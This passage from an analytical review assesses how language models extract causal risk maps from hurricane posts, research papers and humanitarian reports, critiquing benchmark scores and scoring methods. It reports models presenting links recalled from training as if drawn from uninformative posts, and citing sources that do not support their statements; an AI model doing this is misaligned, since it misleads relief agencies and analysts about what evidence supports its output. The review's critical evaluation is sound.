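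| Harvey, Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Harvey, GPT-5.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Harvey, Grok 4.3 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

The two F1 columns differ because the reported one pools nodes and links. An appendix gives the formula:

F1 = 2 × (matching nodes + matching links) / (all nodes and links in both maps)

GPT-5.5 found every node in the Irma reference map, but picking nodes from a supplied list is easier than drawing the right arrows between them. Counting the nodes raises its score from 0.53 to 0.71, which makes its arrows look much better than they are. About a third of the arrows it drew were not in the reference map, and it missed more than half of those that were.

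Grok's lead came mostly from its access to more posts. When Jeong and colleagues gave it the same batches of posts as GPT-5.5, its link recall on Irma fell from 0.57 to 0.43, slightly below GPT-5.5's. xAI does not let outsiders download the posts that Grok retrieves, so nobody can check whether those posts supported Grok's extra links. People who had read the official findings may have written some of the posts long after the storm.

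All three models easily beat the random maps, but those maps are a weak baseline. Jeong and colleagues describe them as joining each pair of variables with a probability of 0.5, which should reproduce between a quarter and a half of the reference links, depending on how the procedure chooses each link's direction. The random maps contained only 8 or 9% of those links, presumably because they used only some of the variables. A better baseline would be a map that the same model draws without any evidence, and the second experiment provides one.

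### Posts with no evidence in them

For this control, Jeong and colleagues switched off external search and used only posts labelled uninformative in the CrisisMMD collection, 677 for Irma and 799 for Harvey. The model's task is to find causal links in the posts, and these posts have none, so the correct output is an empty map.

GPT-5.5 drew maps of both storms. Its link precision was 1.00 on Irma, meaning that every arrow it drew was in the reference map, and 0.47 on Harvey. Grok 4.3 drew a map of Irma with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.25, but declined to draw one of Harvey, citing a lack of evidence. Mistral-7B drew maps of both storms, but they were mostly wrong.

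These percentages describe very small maps. Jeong and colleagues also report how many links one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn each model's map into the reference map. GPT-5.5's control map of Irma contained no wrong links and 28% of the right ones, so its 8.6 edits were all missing links and made up the other 72%. That puts the Irma reference map at about 12 links. A similar calculation gives about 11 for Harvey, and both maps seem to have 8 nodes. The average map that GPT-5.5 drew was then roughly as follows:

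| Posts given to GPT-5.5 | Links drawn | Links also in the reference map |
|---|---|---|
| Irma, relevant posts | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| Irma, uninformative posts | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Harvey, relevant posts | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Harvey, uninformative posts | 3.0 | 1.4 |

So GPT-5.5 could produce well over half of its correct Irma links without any evidence. If those links were also in its map from the relevant posts, which seems likely, then nearly ten thousand posts added about five links, only two of which matched the reference. The map from useless posts was closer to the reference, at 8.6 edits against 9.6 for the map from relevant posts. The relevant posts helped much more on Harvey, where they added about three links, nearly all of which matched.

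The difference may be because Harvey was an unusual hurricane. A model that fills in what hurricanes normally do will draw links that the Harvey report doesn't support, such as deaths from the surge. Jeong and colleagues did not test this explanation. Each control map has about three links, so one or two links account for the whole gap.

The control probably understates how much the models rely on prior knowledge. It used far fewer posts than the main test, about 34 batches for Irma against about 490, assuming the batches were the same size. Because the program merges the results, a link needs to turn up in only one batch to appear on the final map. If a model has a one-in-500 chance of adding a particular unsupported link in each batch, the chance that the link is on the map is about 7% after 34 batches and over 60% after 490. Some of the links that appeared only in the main test may therefore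 be there because the models had more chances to add them. A fairer control would use as many uninformative posts as there were relevant ones.

The published prompt includes no instruction to return nothing when the posts contain no causal links. It gives GPT-5.5 the hurricane's name, a list of variables and an instruction to find relations that are "reasonably implied", which encourages the model to infer links. A stricter prompt might have produced more empty maps.

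### Reading and recall earn the same score

Precision and recall compare two finished lists of arrows, regardless of where each arrow came from. A model that finds "flooding → road closures" in forty posts gets the same credit as one that reproduces it from training. GPT-5.5's control maps of Irma are an extreme case, with perfect precision and no source support.

A model's prior knowledge could include the answers themselves, because the official reports on both storms are years older than GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. The summary of the Harvey report is on a law school's website, and KSAT, a Texas television station, published parts of it in January 2018. Training data from the public web may well include the text that Jeong and colleagues used to make their reference map. A model could then agree with the experts because it was trained on their reports, without learning anything from the posts.

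Recalled links matter less if the goal is only a correct map of Irma, but people read posts during a disaster to learn about the current storm, for which no official report exists yet. A relief agency already knows that hurricanes cause floods. It needs the posts to find out what is different this time, such as a hospital that people can't reach, and recalled links are least useful for that. They may also hide what is different. If a model links deaths to storm surge from memory, its map could direct attention to the coast when the danger is rainwater inland, and the link would look as if thousands of eyewitnesses had confirmed it.

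### Four links in a row

Users of risk maps tend to follow paths, for example from heavy rain to flooding, to power cuts, to a failed water supply, to illness. If each of those four links has a precision of 0.64, and again assuming independent errors, the whole path would be right only about 17% of the time. For it to be right 90% of the time, each link would need a precision of about 0.97.

Longer cascades are also more likely to have missing links. GPT-5.5 found 45% of the reference links for Irma, so on the same assumption it would find all four links of a real four-link cascade only about 4% of the time. Grok 4.3, with a recall of 0.57, would do so about 11% of the time. A cascade with one link missing appears as two unconnected fragments, and a reader has no particular reason to join them.

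Errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that misinterprets "infrastructure damage" may get every arrow at that node wrong and do well elsewhere, which leaves more paths either entirely right or badly wrong. A four-link path would be right 64% of the time if its links were always right or wrong together, and never if every path contained an error. The 17% is a rough estimate, and the study doesn't report enough about individual links to improve on it.

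It may also be too harsh, because it counts real links as errors if the official report doesn't mention them, and eyewitness posts might reveal such links. GPT-5.5 drew about three links for Irma that were not in the reference map. If half of them were real, its true precision would be about 0.82, and the four-link path would be right about 45% of the time. Checking whether they are real would require reading the posts behind them.

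### Two storms from one season

Irma and Harvey were the only events that met both of the study's conditions, a public collection of posts and a standardised official report. The two storms were among the most heavily documented in American history, so a model was probably trained on more text about them than about a cyclone in Mozambique, and the causal links it recalls from training are more likely to be right. Precision could be lower on a less famous disaster. The ten runs don't test this, because they measure only how much a model's answers vary between attempts on the same storm.

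The reference maps are so small that a single link changes recall by 8 or 9 percentage points. They also cover only a small part of the causal chain from hazard to harm. The study doesn't cover earthquakes, epidemics or wars, and it has no cross-domain links like one from a drought to a debt crisis. Such links are likely to be harder to map, because posts about the cause and posts about the effect would come from different people at different times.

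Other reference maps of the same storms could show how much the scores depend on Jeong and colleagues' map. *Decoding multi-hazard disasters* uses impact chains to analyse what Irma did to the Caribbean island of Sint Maarten. Giving a model posts from Sint Maarten would also make it easier to detect whether the model was repeating what it had learned about Irma in the United States instead of using the posts.

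### Declining to answer

In the control, Grok returned a blank map for Harvey. This was the best response any model gave, but the scoring could not reward it. The results table lists "N/A" in that row. An empty map has a link recall of zero, so ranking models by F1 would put the one that responded correctly last. Jeong and colleagues interpret the refusal as a sign that Grok has a stricter threshold for evidence. One refusal is weak evidence for that, since Grok drew nearly four links from equally useless posts about Irma.

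A separate set of tests points the same way. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* consists of factual questions on many subjects, and a model may say that it doesn't know. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that always guesses and never gets partial credit scores 100%, and one that always admits ignorance scores 0%. GPT-5.5's rate was 86%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), and Grok 4.3's was 25%, according to the firm's *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026).

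GPT-5.5 got 57% of its answers right, far more than Grok's 35%. But it also gave more wrong answers, about 37 per 100 questions compared with about 16 for Grok. This fits the control, in which GPT-5.5 drew both maps and Grok, the more cautious model, left one blank.

Newer models differ just as widely. The October figures below are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures are from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

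| Model | Date of figure | Share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

The firm removed the easiest questions in October, so these rates aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. Still, later models are clearly not always more cautious. Artificial Analysis reported in *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) that Grok 4.3's guessing rate was 8 points higher than its predecessor's, and Grok 4.5's rate then rose to 54%. An agency that chose Grok for its restraint in the Harvey test and upgraded a few months later might have ended up with a less cautious model.

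A low guessing rate would also solve only part of the problem. AA-Omniscience detects models that answer when they lack the relevant knowledge. GPT-5.5's links for Irma were all correct, so it may not have been guessing. Instead, it presented general knowledge about hurricanes as something it had found in the posts. Gemini 4 Argon almost never guesses, but it might do the same, because it could be confident that a link is true even if the posts don't support it.

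## Causal links extracted from research papers, policy documents and crisis reports

People who extract a risk map from documents rarely have a fixed list of nodes like the one for Irma and Harvey, so the model has to choose the nodes as well as the links. The documents are also harder to read than a post about a flooded road, because a research paper may spread one causal argument over ten pages and an aid agency's report may cover several crises at once.

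### From a page of text to an arrow

Suppose a central bank reports that "the collapse in coffee exports has drained our reserves", and a food agency in the same country reports that "with reserves low, the government began rationing bread". Turning these sentences into part of a risk map takes six steps, and each can introduce errors.

A program first splits long documents into passages and picks out the relevant ones. In *Verifiable Disaster Storylines and Causal Knowledge Graphs*, Decostanzi, Corbane and colleagues (2026) used four-sentence passages that each overlapped the next by one sentence, and kept the 15 most relevant from the aid reports on each disaster. If a cause is on page 2 and its effect on page 9, no single passage contains both, and the model may never connect them. The file format matters too. In *Guidance on using large language models to extract cause-and-effect pairs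 from texts*, White and Barbrook-Johnson (2025) found that converting a PDF to plain text often doubled the number of pairs GPT-4o extracted, even though the conversion loses any diagrams.

Next, the model looks for causal statements. "Drained" makes the bank's sentence causal, even without the word "cause". Sentences that only report one event after another are harder to classify. *Constructing event graph and mining critical paths of Ebola virus disease* used a language model on outbreak reports from the World Health Organization, and human reviewers agreed with 78 of the 100 relation labels they checked. Most errors confused causation with sequence, often where a report described a response that followed an update on the outbreak.

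The model then labels the cause and the effect, and may use several labels for the same thing. GPT-4o produced both "Increase in UK petrol consumption" and "Higher aggregate consumption of petroleum fuel" from one paper on electric cars. Somebody has to merge these duplicates, and careless merging can do more damage than any other step.

A causal map also has to show whether each link is positive or negative. In another pair from the same paper, "Decrease in pump prices" causes "Increase in UK petrol consumption". The nodes on a map should have neutral names, such as "pump prices" and "petrol consumption", with a negative sign on the arrow between them. GPT-4o also produced labels like "Change in fuel prices", which don't contain enough information to determine the sign. Outcomes with negative names cause a similar problem, since aid that reduces food insecurity and aid that increases food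 security have the same effect but opposite signs. Zhang and Oussalah (2026), in *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models*, corrected for this by labelling outcomes as good or bad. They had time to label only the 941 terms that occurred at least three times, which left 5,080 rarer terms, making up 31% of their records, without a label.

Finally, the program stores the passage that supports each link. However, when White and Barbrook-Johnson asked GPT-4o for a quotation with every pair, it sometimes found only half as many pairs. The quotations were accurate in substance, but GPT-4o had shortened some of them from several sentences to one, so an exact text search would not find them in the original.

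### Two kinds of reserves

After these steps, the two invented reports give two records.

| Cause | Effect | Polarity | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee exports | Reserves | Positive | "The collapse in coffee exports has drained our reserves" |
| Reserves | Bread rationing | Negative | "With reserves low, the government began rationing bread" |

The bank means foreign currency, and the food agency means wheat in silos. As with the maize and crude oil prices in the earlier example, merging the two nodes creates a path that appears in neither report, here from coffee exports to bread rationing. A source supports each link, so checking the links one at a time will not reveal the error. The path is also plausible, because a country short of foreign currency may be unable to import wheat, but the silos may have been empty for another reason, such as a fire.

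This error is most likely in cross-domain maps, because different fields use the same words for different things. Fuller names such as "foreign currency reserves" and "wheat stocks" would prevent the false merge, but the model has to use them before anybody merges the lists.

Automatic merging can go wrong in both directions. Allein and Moens (2026), in *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, merged two event names if their letters were similar enough. Their measure is equivalent to:

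similarity = 2 × length of the longest shared sequence of letters / total length of both names

The shared letters must be in the same order but need not be adjacent, and spaces count. On this measure, "heavy rainfall" and "intense precipitation" score only 0.34, so the program would keep them separate. "Food security" and "food insecurity" score 0.93, above the threshold of 0.85, so the program would merge them even though they are opposites. Comparing meanings instead of letters helps with synonyms, but Allein and Moens found it too coarse when the place or time of an event matters. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) found, while preparing the data for *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, that code for tidying node names tended to combine distinct nodes, such as GDP and GNP.

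Merging too few labels leaves the map in fragments. White and Barbrook-Johnson started with 109 labels from the electric car paper and removed 19 duplicates and 5 errors by hand. The finished map had 85 nodes and 83 links. Connecting 85 nodes takes at least 84 links, so even the cleaned map was in more than one piece.

### Rebuilding the diagrams in research papers

Saklad and colleagues tested the whole task, including the choice of nodes, with a benchmark called ReCITE. They searched two open-access publishers for papers containing the phrase "causal loop diagram" and kept 292 of the 646 they found. Each paper had one main diagram, which student annotators copied out as a list of arrows. A second annotator redid 37 diagrams and agreed almost perfectly, so copying errors explain very little of the results. The average diagram had 25 nodes and 37 links. The researchers then removed the diagrams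 from the papers, along with any text that gave the answer away, such as a table of all the links. The models had to rebuild each diagram from the remaining text, which averaged about 40,000 characters, and were given the number of nodes to find.

The table shows five of the ten models. In the last two columns, the models also had the names of all the nodes.

| Model | Link precision | Link recall | Overall F1 | Link precision, names given | Link recall, names given |
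|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.853 | 0.305 | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.536 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.804 | 0.309 | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.521 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.865 | 0.281 | 0.501 | 0.567 | 0.531 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.773 | 0.231 | 0.460 | 0.513 | 0.512 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.615 | 0.111 | 0.295 | 0.218 | 0.409 |

The precision in the second column is more generous than usual because another language model judged each link and counted it as correct if either the diagram or the text supported it. Between 85 and 90% of the links had some support in the text, but only 17 to 33% were in the experts' diagram. If only those counted, the best F1 for links would be roughly 0.3. The models' maps were therefore largely faithful to the papers but quite different from the diagrams the papers' own authors drew. A paper mentions many more causal relations than its diagram shows, and a model can't be sure which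 ones its authors thought important.

Choosing the same nodes as the experts seems to be a large part of the difficulty, because link recall rose from 0.31 to 0.54 when the models were given the node names. Saklad and colleagues instead blame the low scores on weak causal reasoning, because the node names raised Claude Opus 4.5's F1 only from 0.535 to 0.551. I don't think the F1 comparison shows this, since the 0.535 also counts nodes and uses the generous precision, whereas the 0.551 covers only links and accepts only those in the experts' diagram. Link recall is more nearly comparable. The models reversed fewer than 1.1% of the links they matched, so direction was hardly ever the problem.

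F1 depended most on how explicitly a paper described the nodes in its diagram, and was around half as high for the least explicit papers as for the most explicit. On average, the text mentioned or implied 88% of the nodes. The other 12% were not in the text, so a model that stuck to the text could not have found them.

Paper length made little difference to scores, perhaps because longer papers tended to mention more of their nodes. Scores on the longest quarter of papers differed from those on the shortest quarter by between −0.03 and +0.08. Large diagrams lowered scores mainly for the weaker models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.08 lower on the quarter of diagrams with the most links than on the quarter with the fewest, while the three leading models scored 0.02 or 0.03 lower.

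Models can also omit links that they have the information to draw. One paper, on rural livelihoods in China's Qinba Mountains, calls land and climate fundamental conditions for farming and lists sunshine, rainfall and arable land. Its diagram has an arrow from each of the three to grain output. Rainfall appeared in DeepSeek R1's reasoning but not on its map, which linked arable land to cash crops instead of grain. The map also had an arrow from flexible loans to cash crops that was not in the paper's diagram.

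All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. The tested models may also have seen some of the papers in training, which would inflate their scores. Better reading alone wouldn't let a model reproduce a whole diagram, because part of each one isn't in the text.

### Asking for more links, or for fewer

White and Barbrook-Johnson wrote their guidance for policy analysts who use ChatGPT and cannot program. They started with a simple prompt and added one technique at a time, trying each version three times. They kept a technique if it produced more causal pairs or pairs that looked better. It helped to work on one document at a time, number the instructions, ask for output in a table, and follow up with a request to add missed pairs to the same list. Setting a realistic target also helped. When the prompt mentioned about 50 pairs, GPT-4o no longer stopped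 at around 25.

Other techniques failed. Raising the target to 75 reduced the number of pairs by roughly 30%, and including an example pair made the number less consistent. GPT-4o usually miscounted its own list. When asked to justify its output, it often produced a new list instead. When asked to draw the whole map, it produced a diagram in which most nodes had no connections.

The number of pairs is a risky measure of quality, because a model can raise it by inventing links. White and Barbrook-Johnson also inspected the lists, but they had no reference map and so could not calculate precision or recall. One warning sign they noticed was that GPT-4o sometimes added a second list to reach the target, although the extra pairs generally looked acceptable. Another was that factors from the electric car paper appeared in lists from other documents. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o had come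 to associate their prompt with that paper. A simpler explanation is that the prompt mentions decarbonisation policy, whatever the document is about.

The researchers call the maps preliminary because they expect errors and omissions, and they want people who know the policy to correct and extend the maps in workshops. They did not test whether GPT-4o could distinguish causes from correlations or find feedback loops, so an analyst can't assume it can do either.

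In Zhang and Oussalah's study, by contrast, the models at first extracted far too many links. The researchers searched ReliefWeb, the United Nations' online library of humanitarian reports, for "cash assistance", which means giving people money instead of food or goods. They found 8,029 English reports from 2000 to 2024 on floods, droughts, epidemics and earthquakes. Experts annotated a random sample of 100 and found 220 relations between cash assistance and its outcomes, or 2.2 per report. When the prompt didn't restrict the topic, the models extracted several times as many, because most of the reports also discuss other things. The researchers then told the models to extract only the effects of cash assistance. In the final version, the models also had to find a supporting passage for each link before judging its direction and strength.

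| | Links per report, open prompt | Links per report, restricted | Score, open prompt | Score, restricted | Score, restricted with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 13.8 | 2.8 | 61.4 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.5 | 1.6 | 64.3 | 85.5 | 89.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.4 | 2.2 | 68.2 | 86.3 | 87.2 |

Each score is a weighted average of the F1 scores for cause, outcome, direction and strength of evidence. The scores are much higher than those on ReCITE, mainly because the task is easier. The query already specifies the cause, and the researchers scored direction only where a model had found the right pair. Llama 3.1 8B, after training on Qwen-Plus's output, scored 94.2, higher than Qwen-Plus itself, but the test has only 220 relations, so a gap of three or four points means little.

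Many of the surplus links were probably real effects of other kinds of aid, and they counted as errors only because the question didn't cover them. The effect of the restriction is therefore good evidence for asking narrow questions, but weak evidence that narrow questions stop models from inventing links. The restriction can also make a model leave out too many links. DeepSeek-V3 extracted 1.6 links per report where the experts found 2.2, so it must have missed at least a quarter of them. An analyst who wants all the links among 50 risks would have to run the reports through the model 50 times, once for each cause. This is affordable with a cheap model, and it resembles the node-by-node questioning that worked better than pair-by-pair questioning on the medical diagrams.

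### The European Commission's disaster graphs

The largest collection of extracted maps comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. *Disaster storylines and knowledge graphs from global news with large language models* covers over 3,000 disasters between 2014 and 2024. PreventionWeb's *Dataset uses AI and disaster news to fill in knowledge gaps* gives the number of countries as 175. For each disaster, a program retrieves news articles and a language model condenses them into a "storyline", a structured summary of what happened, why, and whom it affected. The model then turns the storyline into a graph in which every arrow means either "causes" or "prevents".

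The Joint Research Centre's *crisesStorylinesRAG* (2026), the public record of the data, describes how six experts checked 1,000 randomly chosen links. They judged whether the storyline supported each link, which tests only the last step. A link would pass even if it repeated a mistake the model had made while summarising the news. PreventionWeb reports that disaster professionals at a Brussels workshop in June 2025 confirmed the accuracy and practical relevance of the results. But Decostanzi and colleagues, who include several members of the original team, write that most evaluators found the graphs only "somewhat useful".

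Their follow-up tested an improved version on cholera in Haiti, Hurricane Melissa in the Dominican Republic and the fighting in Syria in late 2024. Nine experts judged 28 links and, on average, rated 56.1% as fully supported by the storyline, 30.6% as partly supported and 9.2% as absent from it. Decostanzi and colleagues add the first two figures and conclude that 86.7% of the links are grounded in source material. That figure is too generous, because "partly supported" includes links with only one of their two nodes in the storyline, and the storyline is itself a model's summary. The experts also disagreed a good deal, with agreement of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

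The improved version adds citations to every link. The model turns each finished link into a question, searches the news and aid reports for relevant passages, and writes a short explanation that cites them. The experts rated the usefulness of these citations 4.33 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the causal graphs alone. They considered the graphs oversimplified and potentially misleading unless a person had checked them.

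Separate reviewers found that the cited passages at least partly supported 98.4% of the statements in the explanations of links. The reviewers compared the passages with the explanations, not with the links themselves, so this figure doesn't measure how many links are right. The search for passages also starts from an existing link, so it may find a passage that happens to fit a link the model invented.

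Citations in the storylines were much less reliable, and the cited sources at least partially supported only 65.4% of statements. The model still cited sources when it lacked the evidence to answer. One expert checked citations against the original documents, found discrepancies and gave the system 4 out of 10 for trust, the lowest of the nine scores, which averaged 6.56.

### Steps that nobody wrote down

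Writers often leave out the steps between a cause and its effect. Somebody who writes that climate change causes drought expects readers to fill in the changes in rainfall. Allein and Moens asked language models to supply such steps for 276 cause-and-effect pairs taken from discussions of climate change on Reddit and X. A model might expand the drought example to:

climate change → changed rainfall patterns → longer periods with little rain → drought

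To check the new links, two experts extracted 653 cause-and-effect pairs from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. A program then followed the chains among these pairs, so that if A causes B and B causes C, A and C also count as a pair, giving 1,560 pairs. In the largest test, nine models together produced 76,812 links for the pairs from X. Only 545 of these links could be matched to a path in the database, and 95% of those 545 were valid.

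The 95% is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the database could confirm or contradict only 0.2 to 1.2% of the links across all versions of the method. A link counted as invalid only if the database had a path in the opposite direction. A spurious link between two unrelated events has no path either way, so it was labeled "not verifiable" and left out of the score. The result therefore shows that the models seldom reverse cause and effect, as on ReCITE, but it provides almost no evidence about how often they invent links. The database itself is also vulnerable to the reserves problem, since more than half of its pairs are chains that a program assembled and that the IPCC may never have asserted.

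A model asked to connect two events will usually produce a causal chain, whether or not the events are causally linked. One of the methods builds chains step by step and gives a chain a reward of 1 if it reaches the required effect and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the steps are true. It could produce as detailed a mechanism for a false claim from Reddit as for a true one. Allein and Moens acknowledge that the graphs represent beliefs, some of which may be contested or false. They see the method as a way to show where a causal argument fails.

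An inferred intermediate step could also be useful on a risk map, because a specialist can dispute "changed rainfall patterns" more easily than an arrow straight from climate change to drought. But the inferred step is a hypothesis, even if a text supports the link it explains, so it should be drawn differently, for example with a dashed line.

### What a supporting passage proves

Tracing each link to the passage that states it is a good check on any map. A reader can see who made the claim, when, and about which place, but the passage doesn't prove that the claim is true. The check also exposes links that a model supplied from memory, like those GPT-5.5 produced when given uninformative hurricane posts.

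Zhang and Oussalah's larger analysis shows the difference. They used Qwen-Plus to extract 19,568 records from the ReliefWeb reports and measured how far the reports agreed about the effect of cash assistance on food. Each combination of disaster type and source type counted equally, so that a prolific source could not dominate. If p is the share of the most common finding (better, worse or no change), the score is:

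level of evidence = (p − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

The score is 0 if the three findings are equally common and 1 if all the evidence points the same way. For food, p was 0.91 in favour of improvement, which gives 0.865. The reports therefore agree strongly, but many were written by aid organisations, which have reasons to describe their own programmes favourably. The score would be just as high if all the reports made the same mistake. Zhang and Oussalah say that they measured the convergence of reported evidence, and that their strength labels do not represent the size of an effect.

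Counting passages can also mislead because ten news articles that copy one press release look like ten confirmations, although only one person may have investigated. A missing passage doesn't show that a link is false either, since some ReCITE papers never mention some of the nodes in their own causal graphs.

Sources can also support each link in a path without supporting the whole path. The passages have to use the shared node in the same sense and refer to the same place and time. For example, one quotation may link a fall in coffee exports to lower reserves, and another may link lower reserves to bread rationing, but the first may mean foreign currency and the second grain. Finding out whether the fall in exports led to rationing would require asking the food agency why the silos were empty.

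## System diagrams drawn by models and by expert modellers

Suppose the food agency investigates its empty silos and finds that rationing helped to empty them, because people who heard about it rushed to buy flour. The causes form a loop in which low wheat stocks lead to rationing, rationing leads to more buying, and more buying lowers the stocks further. Modellers draw such systems as causal loop diagrams, maps of signed links that show feedback. The diagrams are a basic tool of system dynamics, a way of simulating complex systems that goes back to Jay Forrester's work around 1960. Published diagrams often come with a written description, so researchers can give a language model the description and compare the model's diagram with the expert's.

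### One sign, two kinds of loop

A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, and a balancing loop counteracts it. Botello, Llinas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automating System Dynamics Modeling*, classify a loop as reinforcing if it has an even number of negative links and balancing if it has an odd number. In the flour example, the loop's type depends on the sign of the middle link.

| Link | If people panic | If shops enforce the ration |
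|---|---|---|
| Wheat stocks → rationing | Negative | Negative |
| Rationing → flour purchases | Positive | Negative |
| Flour purchases → wheat stocks | Negative | Negative |
| Kind of loop | Reinforcing | Balancing |

Both diagrams have the same three arrows, so they would get the same score from a method that ignores polarity, like the one used for the hurricane maps. But rationing empties the silos in the first diagram and protects them in the second, so an official would act differently on each.

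Long loops give more chances for a wrong sign. If a model gets each polarity right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance that a loop of n links comes out as the right kind is:

(1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ) / 2

If 90% of link signs are right and errors are independent, about 76% of three-link loops and 58% of eight-link loops would be correctly identified as reinforcing or balancing, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. Some of those loops would be right only because two wrong signs cancel out.

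### Diagrams from textbooks

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Causal Loop Diagram Generation* (Liu and Keith, 2025) compared the model's diagrams of simple examples from system dynamics textbooks with ones that expert modellers had labelled. Liu and Keith (2024) described 44 diagrams, with one to four loops each, when they presented the work at a conference. One text is about an uncle whose smoking feeds an addiction, which makes him smoke more. Another is about a student with a backlog of assignments, who can either work longer hours or cut corners.

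They tried four ways of prompting text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. The first gave it only the description. The second added a few worked examples. The third also told it to list the variables first, using nouns for which "more" and "less" have a clear meaning, and then add the signed links. The fourth split those two steps into separate requests, as a human modeller might.

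With the more carefully designed prompts, the model's diagrams of simple structures were about as good as the experts'. That is impressive for such an old model, but the test was easy. The texts explain their diagrams almost link by link, and the textbooks came out between 1999 and 2010, so the model may have seen the answers in training.

Larger diagrams were harder, at least for the models of 2024. Hosseinichimeh, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *From text to map*, built a program called SD Bot on GPT-4 Turbo and tested it on 20 published diagrams and their descriptions. It found 59% of the links on average. Grouping their results by the size of the diagram gives:

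| Links in the published diagram | Number of diagrams | Average share of links found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 7 | 71% |
| 9 to 12 | 6 | 61% |
| 17 to 23 | 7 | 45% |

These figures measure recall, so extra links did not lower them. In Forrester's model of a growing firm, SD Bot correctly drew a path from delivery delays through orders for new capacity to production capacity. It then added a direct arrow from delivery delays to production capacity, which created an extra balancing loop, so the diagram shows two stabilising mechanisms where the text describes one.

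Hosseinichimeh and colleagues also tested SD Bot on 30 people's written explanations of why Lake Urmia in Iran was shrinking. SD Bot found 56% of the links that human modellers had coded in these texts. It agreed with the modellers on whether a text contained a loop in 25 of the 30 cases, but a program that always answered "no loop" would have done just as well, because 25 of the texts had no loop. SD Bot detected a loop in only two of the five texts that had one.

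### "The less X, the fewer Y"

An early version of SD Bot drew a negative link from a product's attractiveness to orders when given a sentence in which delivery delays make the product "less attractive" and so reduce orders. The link should have been positive, because attractiveness and orders fall together. The words "less" and "reduces" apparently caused the error. To catch such errors, the researchers had the program check separately how an increase and a decrease in the cause would change the effect. The program also had to consult the original sentence and its own explanation of the link, and this corrected the error.

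Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, found the same mistake on a larger scale. They tested sd-ai, an open-source tool that sends a user's text to a language model and returns a diagram. To keep the models from using prior knowledge, they wrote about invented things, in sentences such as "The more frimbulators there are, the fewer whatajigs there are." Each of the 24 tests had one correct diagram, ranging from a single link to five overlapping loops.

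A separate set of 18 tests checked whether the models followed instructions. The models had to explain the American Revolution or road rage with, for example, no more than five variables or at least eight feedback loops. Many different diagrams could pass, and the tests didn't check whether the links were true.

| Model | Translation tests passed | Instruction tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | 100% | 83% |
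| o1 | 100% | 72% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 88% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 72% |

GPT-4o-mini followed instructions as well as o1 but translated almost nothing correctly. A diagram can therefore have the requested size and number of loops but still have wrong links.

GPT-4o found every link and invented none. All 14 of its failures came from marking positive links as negative when the sentence had the form "the less X, the fewer Y". The failure log for another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, shows how wrong signs affect loops. The model got one sign wrong in a reinforcing loop of two variables and three signs wrong in each of two reinforcing loops of five and six variables, which turned all three into balancing loops. It got four signs wrong in a loop of seven variables, but that loop stayed reinforcing because four is an even number, so checking only the type of loop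 would have missed those errors.

### Later results from BEAMS

The sd-ai tests have since become part of BEAMS, a collaboration based at the University at Buffalo that tests AI tools for modelling. In *BEAMS*, Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026) report results on 53 tests of causal loop diagrams. Seven models from Google and Anthropic, the newest from early 2026, passed between 83% and 100% of the translation tests. Misreading the minus sign is therefore largely a problem of older or smaller models, at least with very simple sentences like those in the tests, which contain no correlations that could be mistaken for causes.

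The same seven models did badly on three new tests based on real situations, such as a pandemic. Experts had listed the variables and links that any good diagram of each situation should contain. A model passed only if its diagram included all of them and gave each link the right polarity. Four models passed one test and three passed none. Metcalf and Schoenberg infer that models struggle to reconstruct mechanisms that experts consider essential, unless the user describes the system in detail.

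Three tests are too few to conclude much from. Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, ran the suite on more models and found that three of them, OpenAI's o4-mini and the open models Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, could pass two of these tests. A diagram fails a test if it misses a single link, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the diagram was mostly wrong. The tests also ignore surplus links, so a diagram full of spurious ones could pass.

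Surplus links seem to have become the more common fault. In the 2025 instruction tests, 40 of the 66 failures came from drawing too few loops. Leitch found that models had the most trouble with upper limits on links. Local models exceeded the limit in 49% of the tests that set one, and cloud models did so in 33%. Both met minimum requirements much more often. The two studies used different models, so the change isn't certain, but a user who wants few spurious links should probably worry more about a crowded diagram than a sparse one.

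### Using a model to review or extend an expert's diagram

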